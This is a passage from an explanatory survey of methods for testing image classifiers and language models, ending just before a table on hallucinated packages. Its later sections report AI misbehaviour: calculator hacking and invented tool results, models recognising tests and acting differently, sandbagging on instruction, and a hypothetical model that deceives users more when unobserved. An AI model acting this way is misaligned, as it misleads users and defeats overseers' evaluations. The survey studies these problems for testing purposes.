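In this invented example, two teams each run 100 tests on a digit classifier that has five faults. The table shows how many failures each fault causes.

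| Fault | Interpolated tests | Extrapolated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 4s with a closed top as 9s | 37 | 0 |
| Misreads faint strokes | 3 | 2 |
| Misreads 7s with a bar | 0 | 4 |
| Misreads 1s with a line at the base | 0 | 3 |
| Misreads 6s that lean backwards | 0 | 3 |
| **Failures** | **40** | **12** |
| **Faults revealed** | **2** | **4** |

The extrapolated tests produced less than a third as many failures but revealed twice as many faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, turn this into a score:

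fault detection rate = faults revealed / min(number of tests, total number of faults)

The minimum is there because a set of three tests can't reveal more than three faults. In the invented example, the interpolated tests score 2/5, or 40%, and the extrapolated tests 4/5, or 80%.

### Do the clusters match causes?

If the failures in a cluster share a cause, training on some of them should fix the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each of the ten largest clusters of misclassified images, they retrained the model on its original data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

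| Classifier | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Retraining on a cluster clearly helps that cluster most. Accuracy on the other clusters hardly depends on which cluster the model trained on. For the 12-layer network, it was always between 27% and 29%. Much of the improvement on other clusters may therefore come from retraining itself, which can correct the model's answers on borderline images whatever the new data are. Retraining a model on the original data alone would have measured the size of this effect.

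The experiment also can't fully establish that the failures in a cluster share a cause. Images in a cluster look alike and often have the same true and predicted classes, so training on most of them would probably help with the rest even if the failures had several causes. A stricter test would compare each cluster with a random group of failures that share the cluster's true and predicted classes, such as trucks mistaken for cars.

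The method can also split one fault into several. If a classifier misreads faint strokes, it may read faint 4s as 9s and faint 8s as 3s, and these failures will probably fall into different clusters. The method treats a fault that appears only once or twice as noise. The clusters are therefore better for comparing two test sets on the same model than for counting the model's faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used them to test whether varied test sets reveal more faults. They measured variety by geometric diversity, det(VVᵀ), where each row of V holds the features of one image. This is the squared volume that the images span in feature space, so near-duplicates add almost nothing. Across random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between diversity and the number of faults was 0.25 to 0.39 for the 12-layer network and the three models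 trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Measures of neuron coverage mostly showed no significant correlation with faults. In preliminary experiments, the team had found no significant correlation between diversity and failure rates, and suspected that redundant failures were hiding one. That explanation is reasonable, but the result would be stronger if they had decided to count faults before they saw the preliminary result.

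### Finding distinct faults with few labels

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the same clustering to evaluate CAFD, a tool that chooses which unlabelled images people should label. CAFD generates nothing. It ranks existing images by how likely the model is to get them wrong, using the model's outputs, the labels of nearby training images, and the concepts that appear in each picture. For each concept, such as "snow", it calculates

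concept failure ratio = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

The clustering identified 319 faults in a CIFAR-10 classifier, 690 in a CIFAR-100 classifier and 5,801 in an ImageNet classifier. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, the inputs CAFD chose revealed about 75 distinct faults, compared with 68 for the next-best method. With 500 labels on ImageNet, CAFD revealed about 405 and the next-best method about 380. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 result as a 22% improvement, but this is the share of the gap between the next-best method and a perfect score that CAFD closed.

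The fault detection rate can fall even when a tester finds more faults. When the labeling budget for CIFAR-10 rose from 100 to 300, CAFD's rate fell from 0.75 to 0.57, but the number of faults it found rose from about 75 to 171. A comparison should therefore give both the number of faults and the rate.

CAFD sets a demanding standard for generated tests, because a tester who can label 100 images could choose informative real ones instead. However, the 319 faults come only from failures on the existing training and test images. Any new fault that a generated test revealed would not be counted, so this list can't show what tests beyond the existing data add.

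### Failure clusters in language models

For text, grouping failures by topic would mix different kinds of mistake. A model might get one history question wrong because it misread a date and another because it missed a "not". *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to group failures by how the model went wrong. GPT-5.2 writes a short description of how the model's answer differs from the correct one, and an embedding model converts the question and description together into a list of numbers. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups similar lists. Failures that share an underlying error form a "failure mode".

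To describe a failure mode, the tool ProbeLLM gives a language model a few failures from the middle of the cluster and some from its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness stops, so that a problem with dates before 1600, for example, isn't described as "bad at history".

ProbeLLM also generates the questions. It divides its effort between "macro" steps, which look for topics unlike those already tried, and "micro" steps, which vary a promising question by changing a name or a detail. It decides what to try next by the score

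failure rate so far + β × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the parent question, n the number to this one, and β sets how strongly the search favours neglected questions. To avoid false alarms, it keeps to questions with answers that it can verify, using web searches and computer code.

Huang and colleagues also propose scoring a set of failures by counting the failures in each mode, up to a cap m, and adding the counts. With a cap of 5, the interpolated tests in the invented example score 5 + 3 = 8, and the extrapolated tests score 2 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 12. Unlike a plain count of faults, this score gives more credit for a fault that several failures support.

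ProbeLLM's search favours questions like those the model has already got wrong, so its failure rates don't measure how often users would see an error. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast had a failure rate of 47% when the search started from questions in the MMLU knowledge test.

### Planted faults in ImageNet classifiers

A researcher who plants a fault doesn't need clustering to know it is there. Dunn and colleagues planted faults to test a generator-based method on 512 × 512 pixel ImageNet photographs.

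Their generator, BigGAN, has 18 layers. The early ones mostly control large features, such as the shape and position of objects, and the later ones control edges and colours. Given a random latent point and a label such as "palace", it produces a picture of a palace. The method then adds a small adjustment pᵢ to the output of each of the first six layers:

new output of layer i = gᵢ(output of layer i − 1) + pᵢ

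All the adjustments start at zero. The method follows gradients to reduce

L(p) = highest confidence in any class other than the target − confidence in the target class + c

and stops when L falls below zero, which means that the classifier prefers the target class, "castle" for example, by more than c. A limit on the total size of the adjustments is meant to keep the picture a palace. In an earlier study by the same team, people judged that about 80% of such images had kept their label. Each test took about 48 seconds to make.

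To plant a fault, Dunn and colleagues retrained a classifier on several hundred hand-picked photographs, some deliberately mislabelled. For the castle fault, they used the label "palace" for every picture with a clear sky and "castle" for every picture with a cloudy sky. They checked on separate photographs that the classifier had learned the bias, then generated 100 tests in each direction. A test counted as detecting the fault if a person could see the relevant feature change in the expected direction, such as clouds appearing over a palace as the classifier's answer changed to "castle".

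| Planted fault | Tests from first class to second that showed it | Tests from second class to first that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
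| Alp if strong colours, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves present, lemon if absent | 69% | 11% |

The method revealed all eight planted faults without being told to look for clouds or tongues. Dunn and colleagues put the figure for existing methods at 0%, but they did not run those methods on the faults. They argued instead that small pixel changes can't turn snow into grass, and that a fixed rule such as adding fog can't make a dog stick out its tongue.

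The argument is sound for tongues but too strong for some of the other faults. Mirroring a photograph moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a screwdriver, so the simple metamorphic relation that a mirrored object keeps its label should expose both faults. The generator did worst on these two. Weakening the colours should likewise expose the fault with alps and volcanoes, and Dunn and colleagues' own survey of earlier work includes tools that change colours.

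The choice of faults also favours the generator. All eight depend on features that vary naturally in ImageNet, and BigGAN learned from ImageNet. The result for lemons was weak, and Dunn and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the generator rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves. If they had planted a fault that depended on something missing from the generator's training data, such as a new company's logo, a rule that pasted in the logo would have had the advantage. A balanced experiment would include both kinds of fault and have someone outside the team choose them.

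It would also need a control, because the table doesn't show how often clouds appear over palaces when the tested classifier has no planted fault. Castles may well appear under clouds more often than palaces do in ImageNet photographs. If so, an ordinary classifier could produce some of the same changes. The low rates, such as 9% for pens, are the hardest to interpret without this comparison.

### Do the two methods find different faults in ordinary classifiers?

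Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, without planting anything. They found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes they tried, but most of the changes involved no feature a person could name. To check whether small pixel changes exposed the same weaknesses, they tested two ResNet50 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist such changes. If both kinds of test depended on the same faults, this training should have helped with both. The table gives the accuracy of the two resistant classifiers on tests made to fool an ordinary one.

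| Ordinary classifier the tests were made for | Pixel-change tests | Generator tests |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| ResNet50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

The resistant classifiers did better on the pixel-change tests in every case, which supports the claim that the faults differ. But the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to about 10 when the ordinary classifier has the same design as the resistant ones. Label errors could explain part of the remaining gap. If about 20% of the generator tests no longer show the original object, a perfect classifier would score only about 80% on them, whereas tiny pixel changes seldom alter what a picture shows. The comparison also used pixel noise rather than fog, rotation or other rules, so it provides little evidence about extrapolated tests of that kind.

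### Retraining on errors inside and outside the distribution

Developers often add failures to the training data to improve a model, so another way to compare tests is by how much retraining on the failures they find helps. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. It found that taking account of the training distribution, both when testing and when retraining, did up to 21.5% better than ignoring it.

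*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) describes a smaller experiment in more detail. A rule-based tool generated the tests by making changes such as rotating an image or altering its colours. An out-of-distribution detector then scored each resulting image, and Berend counted an image as outside the training distribution if its score was beyond the 99th percentile for the training data. The same rules therefore produced both the errors inside the distribution and those outside it.

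The share of errors outside the training distribution depended heavily on how the tool selected its tests. On CIFAR-10, it was 55% (13,663 of 24,646 errors) when the tool selected tests to activate as many neurons as possible, and 10% when it used a finer measure that divides each neuron's activity into ranges. On MNIST, the shares were 13% and 8%, respectively. Many rule-based failures were therefore classified as inside the training distribution, which is another reason not to treat every rule-based test as extrapolated.

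Berend then retrained the models on their original data plus 10,000 errors and tested them on 2,000 other errors. Models retrained on errors from inside the distribution were 10.05% more accurate than models retrained on a random mixture. When the added errors all came from outside the distribution, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

Such a large fall suggests that something was wrong with many of the outside errors. Nobody checked whether people could still recognise the images or whether the labels were still right, and training on thousands of mislabelled pictures would harm any model. The figures also don't include the models' performance on ordinary test images. They are a good reason to check unusual failures before training on them, but they don't show that training on valid inputs from outside the distribution is harmful.

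### Valid errors beyond the training distribution

*DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argued that testers miss important errors if they test only within the training distribution, because an oddly written digit can be far from the training data and still be a digit. Xie had also worked on *Cats are not fish*.

Their tool, also called DistXplore, changes a whole set of images at once. It starts with 100 training images of one class, say 4s, and shifts, rotates, brightens or otherwise alters them. A genetic algorithm keeps the versions whose outputs from the model look most like its outputs for real images of another class, say 9s. DistXplore measures the difference between two sets of outputs, X and Y, by their maximum mean discrepancy:

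MMD(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

where k is a similarity score that is highest for identical outputs. The result is close to zero when the two sets have nearly the same distribution. Limits on the changes are meant to keep each 4 readable as a 4. The resulting images can lie outside the distribution of ordinary 4s while looking to the model like typical 9s, so whether they are "outside" depends on whether a tester compares pixels or outputs.

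Wang and colleagues compared DistXplore with 14 other methods on ten models. For each model, people checked 10,000 of the errors DistXplore found, and they judged at least 95% valid on every dataset. The researchers report no such figure for the other methods.

They were most interested in failures that a safety monitor would miss. One monitor they used flags an input if an attacker could change the model's answer to it unusually easily. On average across two MNIST and two SVHN models, it caught 52% of DistXplore's errors and 80% of those from one version of DeepHunter, which uses similar image changes. It caught 99% of the errors from a tool that used a variational autoencoder to stay inside the training distribution. In a product with such a monitor, most errors of this last kind would not reach users.

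The raw error counts are much less useful. On one SVHN model, DistXplore found 29,627 errors in 10 minutes, while the autoencoder tool found 99 in 96 minutes. The autoencoder tool succeeded on 99% of its starting images, and in every test its error count was about 100 times its success rate, so it probably stopped after one error per image, while DistXplore kept counting. Wang and colleagues didn't give the tools equal running times either.

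Their retraining results come closest to showing whether the two kinds of test reveal the same faults. They retrained an SVHN model on errors from each tool, then tested it on new inputs that the original model had got wrong. The first column below shows where the added training errors came from, and the others show the accuracy on each group of new inputs. The mixed group contains equal numbers from the autoencoder tool, HDA and LSA. HDA also tries to stay inside the distribution, while LSA, a version of DeepHunter, looks for inputs unlike the training data.

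| Retrained on errors from | DistXplore's errors | DeepHunter's errors | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 60% | 48% | 87% |
| DeepHunter | 27% | 32% | 79% |
| LSA | 40% | 35% | 85% |
| Autoencoder tool | 4% | 12% | 70% |
| HDA | 3% | 11% | 71% |

Retraining on the autoencoder tool's errors fixed only 12% of DeepHunter's errors, whereas the model retrained on DeepHunter's errors got 79% of the mixed group right. Only a third of that group came from LSA, so even if the model got all of those right, it must also have fixed at least two-thirds of the errors from the autoencoder tool and HDA. On this evidence, the rule-based tests covered much of what the in-distribution tests revealed, but the in-distribution tests covered little of what the rule-based tests revealed.

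The results may also reflect the difference between noise and rotation, rather than between the inside and the outside of the distribution. In this study, the autoencoder tool and HDA both changed images by adding noise, while DeepHunter could also shift and rotate them. A tool that generates new digits from a latent space, such as Byun and colleagues', might have done better. Another possible explanation is that errors that depend on slight noise disappear after almost any retraining. The published comparison doesn't include a model retrained on its original data alone, which would help test this.

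The exact percentages may also be unreliable. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 49% for the model retrained on the autoencoder tool's errors, but that model's accuracies on the four groups of test errors (these three and a group of adversarial examples) average only 34%.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares interpolated and rule-based tests on the same model, with the same budget and the same validity check. Maryam and colleagues had people check the results of their benchmark, but they compared generative models with each other and counted failures instead of faults. In 11% of Cho and colleagues' tests of language models, the relations caught something that labels had missed, but the comparison was with existing labelled inputs, not generated ones.

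A fair comparison would start with a model whose training data are open, so that researchers can measure which tests fall within them. Each method would get the same number of human judgements, say 1,000, since checking is usually the largest expense. The researchers would separately report computing time and the hours spent training the generator or writing the rules. A third group of tests should consist of real inputs chosen by a tool like CAFD. If these reveal as many faults as the generated tests for the same number of judgements, generating tests may not be worth the effort.

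The same people should judge every method's reported failures, following the checking procedure described earlier.

The researchers would then pool the confirmed failures and cluster them together, because clustering each method's failures separately would make it impossible to tell which faults they share. A foggy castle and a clear one may still land in different clusters, because fog changes the features VGG-16 extracts, even if the tested model got both wrong for the same reason. The two methods would then seem to complement each other more than they do. The researchers can check for this by retraining the model. If training on the interpolated failures in one cluster also fixes the extrapolated failures in another, and retraining on the original data alone doesn't, the two clusters probably share a fault.

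A method can seem to miss a fault simply because the sample of confirmed failures is small. If a fault causes 1% of the failures a method finds, a random sample of 300 failures has a 5% chance of containing none caused by that fault (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a sample of 50, the chance is 61%.

For the same reason, the overlap between the two methods needs a baseline, so each method should be run at least twice with different random choices. If two runs of the interpolated tests share only 60% of their faults, a 60% overlap with the extrapolated tests is no evidence that the methods find different things.

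Finally, the researchers should collect failures from the model in use and work out which of the known faults caused them. Suppose people trace 100 mistakes that the invented digit classifier makes in use. Closed-top 4s account for 70, faint strokes for 15, barred 7s for 8, 1s with a base line for 5 and backward-leaning 6s for 2. The interpolated tests revealed only two of the five faults, but those two caused 85 of the mistakes. The four faults that the extrapolated tests revealed caused 30. In a country where most people put a bar through their 7s, the faults revealed by the extrapolated tests could easily cause more of the mistakes than those revealed by the interpolated tests.

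## Testing language models on the inputs users will send

A language model's failure rate depends on what its users ask, which can be anything from homework to contract law, just as a digit classifier's depends on how its users write their 7s. If a model is in use or close to release, the tester usually wants to know how often it will fail on those users' requests. The deployment distribution is therefore the natural reference for the test, and closeness to the training data is only a partial guide.

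### Training data and user requests

The two distributions can differ in both directions, as these invented examples show.

| | Common in use | Rare in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Well covered in training data** | Fixing a common Python error | Summarising an eighteenth-century sermon |
| **Barely covered in training data** | Using a software library released last week | Solving a puzzle in an invented alphabet |

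A tester who tried only inputs close to the training data would miss the questions about the new library, which many users might ask. A tester who looked only for inputs far from it might spend as much effort on the invented alphabet as on the library.

The deployment distribution is also easier to sample, because developers have records of past conversations. A search of the training text, by contrast, can miss reworded duplicates. A chat model has no single training distribution, because developers train it in several stages on different data.

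A representative test set contains each kind of request in about the same proportion as users send it. A targeted test set contains inputs chosen or written to provoke failures, such as prompts altered by rules or questions generated by ProbeLLM. Either kind can include inputs from inside and outside the training data.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can't collect conversations with a model that nobody has used yet, but can replay conversations with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

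1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Count how often each listed misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model and compare them with the forecast.

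The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

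They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as replies that are hateful or encourage emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. GPT-5 graded every reply, before and after release. If the grader consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the measured rate would both be too low, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

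### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of challenging prompts across nine categories of misbehaviour and three model releases. The challenging prompts came from real users, and OpenAI had selected them because they made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%).

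Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they indicated no direction of change. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation scores 20 and the challenging prompts 16. The simulation did better in each comparison, but the number of cases is small.

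Selected prompts can mislead, as the results for help with violent crime show. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.1, the rate on the challenging prompts was about 200 times the rate in real use. OpenAI doesn't present such figures as real-world rates, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average use.

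The size of each rate was harder to forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
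| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate about 3 times too low.

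Williams and colleagues tested that simple assumption as a rival forecast for all 20 categories. They scored each forecast rate p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies they checked and K is the number that misbehaved. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the study found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates. Most of the simulation's extra loss came from made-up facts and calculator hacking.

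The simulation's forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. It is therefore mainly useful for detecting large changes. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only for those categories.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence because the team finalised them before looking at the real rates, although they improved the simulation after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. They also found that the simulation would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, so it gives little indication of how many others the method would catch.

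### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model ask different things, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

where A is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and B is its simulated rate on its own. The first part measures the effect of different conversations and the second the effect of the simulated setting.

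The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setting and real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used for real users, which they say they have since fixed. Changes in user traffic may be harder to handle, because they can happen when a new tool appears or the school year starts. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

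Tool use also makes testing harder. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and a tester can't safely let an unreleased model run them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the commands. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to outside services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

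OpenAI has since used simulated coding tasks in safety reports. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats.

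Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. About two-thirds of the conversations in the paper's sample had no more than two user messages.

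Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios meant to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For 11 models from several companies, the ranking by WildChat failures agreed with the published Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may be because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also matters in extreme situations, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failings, such as complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. In either case, two methods can rank models identically while finding different faults in each model.

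### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

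The traditional tests included mathematics competition problems, coding benchmarks and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Many were easy to spot from their format, such as a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored appeared in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

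Testing a model on the inputs users will send matters if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 out of 1,000 conversations it thinks are real, but in 1 out of 100,000 it recognises as tests. A tester who ran 100,000 obvious tests would expect to see one deception and might conclude that the model was very safe. Running more tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong deception rate.

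Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced their alignment test results. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it often showed awareness of the tests. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

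A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a sign of this in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged the activity separately for test and deployment contexts, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new prompts. In four sets of prompts meant to test for deception, the method classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests.

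They also instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line suggesting that the model was in real use restored 83% of the lost accuracy. This shows that a short cue about the setting can greatly change a test result, though not that the model would underperform without being told to.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test measures honesty or obedience, because the model may also be able to tell which answer would pass. It probably matters less for mistakes the model can't avoid by trying, such as those caused by not knowing a fact. Changing a few words of a real conversation keeps most of its natural context, so the model may be less likely to recognise the test than if the scenario were written from scratch.

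### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing an example of it. Over a billion conversations with users, the failure will occur about 100 times.

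If a tester sees no failures at all, the same formula limits how common they can be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

so with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 3/n. After a million conversations without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The rule assumes that the sample is representative and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

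OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of must be more common than that to be found, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

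Jones and colleagues try to predict rarer failures by extending a trend. They estimate how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce a harmful reply, then look at the highest probabilities. The logarithm of these probabilities follows a power law as the sample grows, so they extend the curve to predict how dangerous the worst prompts would be among as many prompts as real users send.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safety-trained version of the same model, which fails far more often. They mix the two versions' scores for possible next words and use the results to estimate the safer version's failure rate. For the small model Qwen 3 4B, this took one-thirtieth as many samples as counting failures directly. Both methods depend on a pattern continuing into a range with few or no failures to check it against.

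### Oversampling risky conversations

A tester can also fill a sample with conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for having done so. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a way to extend their method. The corrected estimate is

rate in use = (1/n) × Σᵢ fᵢ × Q(xᵢ) / S(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on conversation xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Q(xᵢ) is how common that conversation is in the deployment distribution, and S(xᵢ) is how common it is in the tester's sampling scheme. A conversation that the tester made 50 times as common counts for a fiftieth as much.

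Suppose 1% of conversations involve a user in distress, and a model gives dangerous advice in 1 out of 1,000 of them and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A representative sample of 20,000 conversations would have only an 18% chance of containing a failure. If the tester instead samples 10,000 conversations with distressed users and 10,000 others, about 10 failures should appear. Conversations with distressed users make up 1% of real use but 50% of the sample, so the tester weights each failure by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated overall rate is 10 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

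However, the tester doesn't know that the model never fails elsewhere. With no failures in the 10,000 other conversations, the upper limit from the 3/n rule is 30 failures per 100,000 there. A representative sample of 20,000 with no failures would have given a limit of 15 per 100,000. The skewed sample is better at finding the expected failure but worse at ruling out unexpected ones.

The method also helps more when the tester can better predict which conversations will go wrong. OpenAI has used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that those conversations were about twice as likely to contain problems. That gain is modest compared with the invented example, where distressed users account for every failure. OpenAI also describes a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose conversations worth evaluating.

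The correction only works if the tester knows Q, at least for broad groups of conversations. Testers usually can't tell how often users would send something like a made-up prompt, so they can't convert a high failure rate on made-up prompts into a failure rate in use.

### Repeating the same prompt

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a prompt safely several times and then fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark through two small models. They collected 5 replies to each prompt in one run and 150 in another.

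| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

Sampling 30 times as many replies per prompt barely changed the overall failure rate, but it doubled or more than tripled the number of prompts known to cause failures. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, 5 replies have a 5% chance of revealing it and 150 replies have a 78% chance. After 5 safe replies, a prompt's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

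Some of the extra failing prompts may be grading errors. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and when one of the researchers checked 200 of them, about a fifth of those labelled unsafe were actually safe. A prompt counted as failing if the judge flagged even one of its 150 replies, so each prompt had many chances to be counted as failing by mistake.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. They trained a program on the results of the first five tries to make this prediction from each prompt's wording and meaning. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Counting how many of the 20 most similar prompts had already failed worked nearly as well. Because hidden failures tended to occur on prompts similar to known failures, a tester with a limited budget can start with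 such prompts.

To estimate an overall failure rate, a tester should use most test runs on new prompts. Running the same prompt repeatedly is more useful when a single failure would be serious or an attacker could keep trying.

### Synthetic prompts and invented packages

Some failures are easier to find with prompts that no user wrote. Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package, a ready-made bundle of code, that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

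*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models do this. Each model received about 20,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and about 20,000 that a language model had written. There were two sets of each kind. This task has an unusually good test oracle, since a program can look up each package name in the official registries. The table shows what percentage of the packages each model mentioned did not exist.

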